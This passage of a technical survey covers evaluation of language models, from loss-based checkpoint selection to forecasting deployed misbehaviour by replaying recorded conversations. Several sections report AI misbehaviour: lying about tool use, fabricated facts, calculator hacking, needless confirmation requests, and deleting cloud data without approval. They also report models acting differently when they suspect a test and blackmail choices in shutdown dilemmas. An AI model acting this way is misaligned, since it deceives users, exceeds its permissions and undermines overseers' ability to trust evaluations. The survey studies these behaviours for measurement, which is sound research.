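Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, prepared 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model with different training objectives, data mixes and filtering. They fine-tuned each variant on three groups of tasks and compared the results with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Across 1,225 pairs of variants, the one with lower perplexity performed better in 33%, 38% and 35% of cases for the three groups, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

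A likely reason is that ordinary perplexity favours models trained only to predict the next token. Some of the variants had learned to fill gaps in text, which makes them worse at next-token prediction but can prepare them well for fine-tuning. Perplexity on a gap-filling task identified the better variant in 70%, 62% and 61% of pairs. The best single predictor, right in 70% to 77% of pairs, was a short test in which the models answered questions from retrieved documents after seeing five examples. However, that test is a small downstream benchmark rather than a loss.

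### Settings within one recipe

The strongest evidence for loss as a selection tool comes from a much narrower comparison. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four customers' tasks. They produced 224 fine-tuned models by varying the learning rate, the number of examples per update, and whether they trained all the parameters or used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a frozen model. They measured each model's loss on 200 test examples, and an AI judge graded its responses to the same examples.

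With the model, task and training method held fixed, runs with lower loss tended to get better grades. The rank correlations between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across the four combinations of model and method. Of the 16 results for individual tasks, 14 were in the expected direction. The two exceptions each came from eight runs with nearly equal losses.

Two features of the study probably strengthen the relationship. The developers had refined every training example until it passed the same kind of evaluation that the judge later applied, so a model that moves closer to the training text should also get better ratings from the judge. The runs also covered a wide range of learning rates, including poor ones, and separating a badly tuned run from a good one is easier than ranking several good ones. O'Neill and colleagues had to exclude four runs whose outputs did not end, a fault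 that a developer should check for separately.

The relationship was weaker across model families. Among nine models without fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but received lower grades. The relationship also weakened across training algorithms. Muon gave slightly lower losses than the usual AdamW, by at most 0.012 nats, but the judge's grades did not clearly differ. The Muon models scored 9 points higher, however, on the instruction-following test IFEval, which was not part of their training.

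### Choosing a checkpoint or a number of epochs

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out text begins to rise. O'Neill and colleagues tested this practice by training on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs (complete passes through the data). Held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, but the judge's grades stayed level or improved up to eight epochs.

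Stopping at two epochs could still have been the right decision, because longer training eroded general instruction-following on some tasks, which the loss did not measure. In one case, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. The loss also didn't indicate how large the decline would be. Of two eight-epoch runs with different learning-rate schedules, the one with a loss of 0.13 scored 15% on IFEval, while the one with a loss of 0.14 scored 39%.

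Training AI agents produces the same conflict between loss and performance. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) covers agents that answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. In 10 of 11 runs, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss instead of the most accurate one would have lowered pass@1 by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. Luck inflates these figures slightly because the most accurate checkpoint was picked by its own test score, but with 3,000 questions, luck is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

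In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents trained for 50 epochs on simulated science experiments also often improved after their held-out loss had started to rise. Cowling's robot study, described earlier, found a similar rise in held-out loss while the robot's predicted actions improved or stayed level. The best checkpoint can depend on the training method even when the loss curves look alike. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three variants of a method, each of which had its lowest loss near step 600. One variant was most accurate at that point, and the other two were most accurate at the final checkpoint, step 1,396. Only four checkpoints of each variant went through the full agent tests, so accuracy could have peaked at a step that wasn't tested.

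One likely explanation is that repeated training makes a model more confident, and a mean logarithmic loss heavily penalizes a few confident misses. Suppose a model gives the reference token a probability of 0.90 at each of 99 positions and 0.1 at the 100th. After further training, the probabilities are 0.99 at the 99 positions and one in a million at the 100th. The mean loss rises from 0.127 to 0.148 nats, but the chance of sampling the reference token at all 99 positions rises from 0.003% to 37%. If the 100th position was a choice between two equally good words, the model has become much more reliable.

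Developers can instead test checkpoints on real tasks, but the test questions are limited too. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a selection rule may do better than choosing by loss and still do no better than keeping the final checkpoint. When success keeps improving after the loss starts to rise, the final checkpoint is a strong choice that requires no search, so developers should include it in the comparison.

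Averages of task measures can also mislead. Shi and Chen note that someone who repeated the published comparison for their text-shortening model would choose the checkpoint from step 2,200, but Shi and Chen released a different one after tests on real workloads.

### Token statistics on expert solutions

A different summary of the same predictions can be more informative than their mean loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 18 reasoning models from six families read worked solutions that three strong models, the experts, had written for problems from six difficult benchmarks. At each token, Patel and colleagues recorded ten statistics, such as the rank of the expert's token in the reading model's predictions. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving rare tokens more weight, which produced 80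 measures. They then tested how well different signals ranked the models on benchmarks they had not used to choose or combine the measures.

| Signal | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

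Comparing 0.81 with 0.36 overstates the advantage of token statistics over loss, because the two signals come from different texts and the learned combination was also trained on benchmark results from 60% of the models and four of the six benchmarks. The 0.54 figure more fairly indicates what a single statistic can do. The comparison does not include unweighted loss on the expert solutions, which would show how much of the improvement comes from using more relevant text.

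Patel and colleagues' procedure most often chose as the best measure the share of positions where the model's most likely token matched the expert's, with more weight on rare tokens. The penalty for a miss doesn't depend on how low a probability the model gave the expert's token, so one extremely unlikely token cannot dominate the average as it can with a logarithmic loss. An evaluator who already scores a context bank can calculate this measure with almost no extra computation.

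Patel and colleagues also forecast the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model late in training from checkpoints in the first 6% of the run. Over ten easier benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points using token statistics and 5.9 using loss on web text, though loss was the better predictor on three of them. No single statistic worked best everywhere, so a developer needs some earlier benchmark results to choose one. The tests did not cover agents, open-ended writing or long documents.

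### Percentiles of the loss

Computing the coverage profile requires the reference's own probabilities, which are unknown for text written by people. In distillation, the reference is the teacher, so its probabilities are available. The evaluator samples responses from the teacher, computes each token's probability under the teacher (p_T) and the student (p_S), and sums ln p_T − ln p_S over each response. The share of responses whose sum is at least ln N estimates Cov_N. Responses sampled from the student can't provide this estimate, because Cov_N is defined as an average over the reference's responses.

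The same totals give percentiles. If the 95th percentile is below ln N, the student misses at most 5% of the responses in the bank. In the earlier example, every percentile is 1 for Model A. For Model B, the median is 0 and the 99th percentile is 10, which shows the problem hidden by its low mean. Rare misses take many responses to find. A student that misses none of 300 independent responses could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

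The evaluator should keep only responses that a grader has marked correct, since there is no benefit in covering the teacher's mistakes. In long responses, small differences in wording add up until the student appears to miss a solution that it would phrase differently. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of final answers instead of full responses. However, estimating those probabilities usually means sampling complete responses, which takes about as much compute as running the benchmark.

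### Tournaments between checkpoints

When the reference's probabilities are unknown, an evaluator can compare the checkpoints with one another. In the tournament proposed by Chen and colleagues, the evaluator computes the probability each checkpoint gives to each response in the same stored set of reference responses. The evaluator then compares each checkpoint with every other one and finds the share of responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's result is the largest of these shares, and the checkpoint with the lowest result wins.

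With N = 10, Model A wins. Model B never gives a response ten times as much probability as Model A does, so Model A's result is 0%. Model B's result is 5%, because Model A gives about 8,100 times as much probability as Model B to the responses that Model B misses. With N = 2, Model B wins, because it gives at least twice as much probability as Model A to 95% of responses. The evaluator should therefore set N close to the number of attempts that users will have.

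The method has only a loose mathematical guarantee. In one version, for N = 100, the share of responses the winner misses at a threshold of 1,000 is at most roughly the share the best candidate misses at a threshold of 10, plus a fixed allowance of around 10 percentage points and a term that shrinks as the number of stored responses grows. A more elaborate tournament removes the fixed allowance, but it requires new samples from the checkpoints and a candidate that is close to the reference on every response. On the graph task, the simple tournament chose checkpoints with higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

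## Forecasting behaviour in deployment from recorded conversations

Evaluators cannot establish a claim about deployment from a benchmark gain alone. They also need to compare it with outcomes in use. Frozen contexts can help with this comparison if they come from real use and the evaluator grades what the model writes in them.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave once deployed. They replayed recorded ChatGPT conversations with the model when it was about to replace the current one, and based the forecast on its replies.

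### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The evaluator draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate model, X, then writes the next reply in a copy of the product's environment. An automated audit searches these replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, and the evaluator adds any new kinds to the tracked categories. Another model grades each final reply, using a separate prompt for each category. The evaluator then freezes the prompts and uses the share of replies flagged in each category as the forecast. After X is released, the evaluator runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the resulting rates with the forecast.

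With h for a recorded conversation, D_Y for the mix of conversations that users had with Y, and g_c for a grade of 1 when a reply shows behaviour c and 0 otherwise, the forecast is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_X(\cdot\mid h)}\big[g_c(h,y)\big].$$

This has the same form as the benchmark score S, but uses recorded conversations instead of test prompts. Like a same-context loss, it holds the contexts fixed, but the model writes a whole reply, which is graded for the behaviours in question. Those behaviours would barely affect a teacher-matching loss, because they occur in a tiny share of replies and the loss is averaged over all tokens.

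The forecast predicts the grader's labels, though, so both the forecast and the later measurement omit any misbehaviour the grader overlooks. Some graders also need the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because they look for mismatches between that reasoning and what the model told the user. These graders would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

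### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations whose users had allowed this, and removed identifying details. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, of which 11 covered harmful content or conduct towards vulnerable users and 9 mostly covered deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

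The table shows selected results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
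| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most accurate forecast is in the first row, where the method predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. The least accurate is in the last row, where the forecast was 21 times too low and implied a large fall in a behaviour that became three times as common. The forecast rate of 1.7 in 100,000 amounts to three or four cases in 200,000 replies. Chance variation in such a small count could explain a true rate of about 5 in 100,000, but not 35.

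#### The direction of change

A developer often needs to know only whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

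The gap between the two methods looks less decisive in the published results for each category. The methods differed on five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right on all five. A split this one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Three of the five concern extremist content, where no model produced any violations on the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

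The simulation also has a practical advantage, because one random sample of conversations can be used for every category, whereas each set of difficult prompts has to be collected separately. The simulation correctly predicted 84% of the large changes across all the tracked categories, including those the difficult prompts do not cover.

#### The size of the rates

Over 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

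The correlation is weak evidence that the method can predict change, because some behaviours are always hundreds of times more common than others. A new calculation from the published GPT-5.4 rates gives a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. As with action error in the robot study, a strong correlation can come almost entirely from a difference that was already known.

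Williams and colleagues made that comparison themselves, with a stricter measure. Their main hypothesis, registered in advance, was that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same. For a forecast rate p, and K flagged replies among N, they scored each category by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

which is the cross-entropy of the forecast against what happened. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66. There is therefore no evidence of an overall gain over assuming no change. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had the smaller error in 8, and among the other 9 it did so in 3.

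A few categories dominate this score, because the penalty for being wrong by a given factor grows with how common the behaviour is. Relative to the assumption of no change, the simulation lost 10.0 ten-thousandths of a nat on fabricated facts, gained 9.7 on lying about tools, and lost another 5.7 on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories together added only about 0.5 to the final deficit of 6.5. A test that depends so heavily on three categories is unlikely to detect a modest advantage, so the result leaves open whether the simulation has one.

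The simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they filed before release were not significantly better than either alternative.

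All 20 categories are faults, so the study supports claims about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary ChatGPT use, but does not show whether the model solves more of its users' problems. OpenAI suggests that the same method could forecast any property of a model's replies, but forecasting usefulness would require a grader that can identify replies that helped.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful environment

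A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{older conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}.$$

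The first ratio keeps the model and the environment the same and changes only the conversations. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model on the same kind of conversations, so a perfect replay would make it 1. If older conversations doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the two effects would cancel out and the forecast would be right by accident. The crossed test of contexts and checkpoints described earlier separates causes in a similar way, but it has no real-world outcome to compare with.

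The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since changed their software. Tools also make replay difficult, because a web search repeated weeks later returns different pages.

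This is encouraging for the use of frozen contexts, since engineers can fix a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the four models are closely related, and a release that gave users a new tool or a much more capable assistant could change their conversations far more. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work in such cases.

Conversations also change while a model stays in service. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of that variation reflects updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. The best source of contexts is probably the latest few weeks of use, rather than the longer periods Williams and colleagues sampled.

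#### Later releases

OpenAI's later reports show that such forecasts are hard to keep checkable. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental" and notes sizeable differences between replayed and real rates for the same model. Two months later, in its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. A developer who wants to learn from a forecast has to keep both the predicted numbers and the whole measurement procedure unchanged until the outcomes arrive.

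The GPT-5.6 report compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, which cancels out a bias common to both. If the environment halves the rate of a behaviour for both models, the ratio between the two rates is still correct. The correction fails if the environment affects one model more than the other, as it might when only one of them tends to misuse a tool. The replay had also become more faithful by then. For GPT-5.5, replayed and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour.

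### Single replies, tools and rare events

The simulation replaces only one reply, so the old model wrote the earlier turns and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. If the new model tends to misunderstand a first request, for example, users will send more corrections, and the old conversations contain too few of them. The comparison above includes this effect, because GPT-5.4 had written the earlier turns of its own conversations, and the difference stayed within a factor of 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But some failures develop only over long exchanges. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs separate tests in which a simulated user responds to the model.

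Tools are harder to handle when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

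To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real continuation of a session next to the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. They had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, which may have inflated the result. With newer models and a newer judge, the figure was about 42%.

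OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a recent use of the method on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra referred in its reasoning to possibly being in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning included such a reference, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, although it can't rule out suspicions that never appeared in the written reasoning.

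Any random sample of conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and finding no cases in 200,000 replays is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 67,000. An evaluator could sample risky conversations more often and then correct the count, so that a case from a type of conversation sampled 50 times too often counts as one fiftieth of a case. Williams and colleagues leave this for future work. This method would still miss failures that depend on a new ability if no old conversation gives the model occasion to use it, so developers still need people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

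The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A retrospective run showed that the audit would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, though, so this result is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer behaviours.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. With the public conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less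 in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. Within each category, the models' ranking in WildChat replays had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. The second figure is more informative because stable differences between categories can't produce it. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replays at about its real rate, even though the volunteers had used models without that fault.

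The substitute works worst for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 over all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. The two figures were probably calculated with different kinds of average. It is still plausible that errors are larger in the six categories, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

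Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside group can therefore use public conversations to estimate which faults are common in a chat model. To predict the behaviour of a coding agent, it would need recordings of agents at work.

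### Tests that models recognise

Another advantage of recorded conversations over benchmarks is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For ordinary benchmarks, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%, with 99.9% for AIME and 100% for SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software.

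The judgements relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They show that a model can recognise a benchmark when asked, but they don't show whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result. GPT-5.2 never mentioned a test of its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, in its reasoning on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. A model that recognises an AIME problem as an exam question still has to solve it, so this recognition probably has little effect on claims about accuracy.

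Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters much more for claims about conduct. In a set of tests for scheming, which give a model an opportunity to deceive or sabotage, references to being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. According to Transformer, a news site that covers AI, Apollo Research ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way when the model so often suspected a test.

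### When training targets the test

A benchmark can also lose its value as evidence when its situations are too similar to those in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma. For instance, the model might discover both an engineer's plan to shut it down and emails it could use for blackmail. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over three such tests.

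| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model declining the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good on these tests alone. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often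 than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison by Kutasov and colleagues is better evidence.

After such training, the dilemma test is much like a context bank. It still measures whether the model has learned to act well in these situations, but no longer indicates how it acts elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. They prefer training data that looks unlike the test, because the model then has to improve on the test by learning something that also applies in other situations.

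Replayed conversations could lose their value in the same way. If a developer trained a model to satisfy the graders used in the simulation, both the forecast and the measured rate after release would improve, because the same graders produce both. Detecting this would require a second grader that wasn't used in training, or people reading a sample of the replies.
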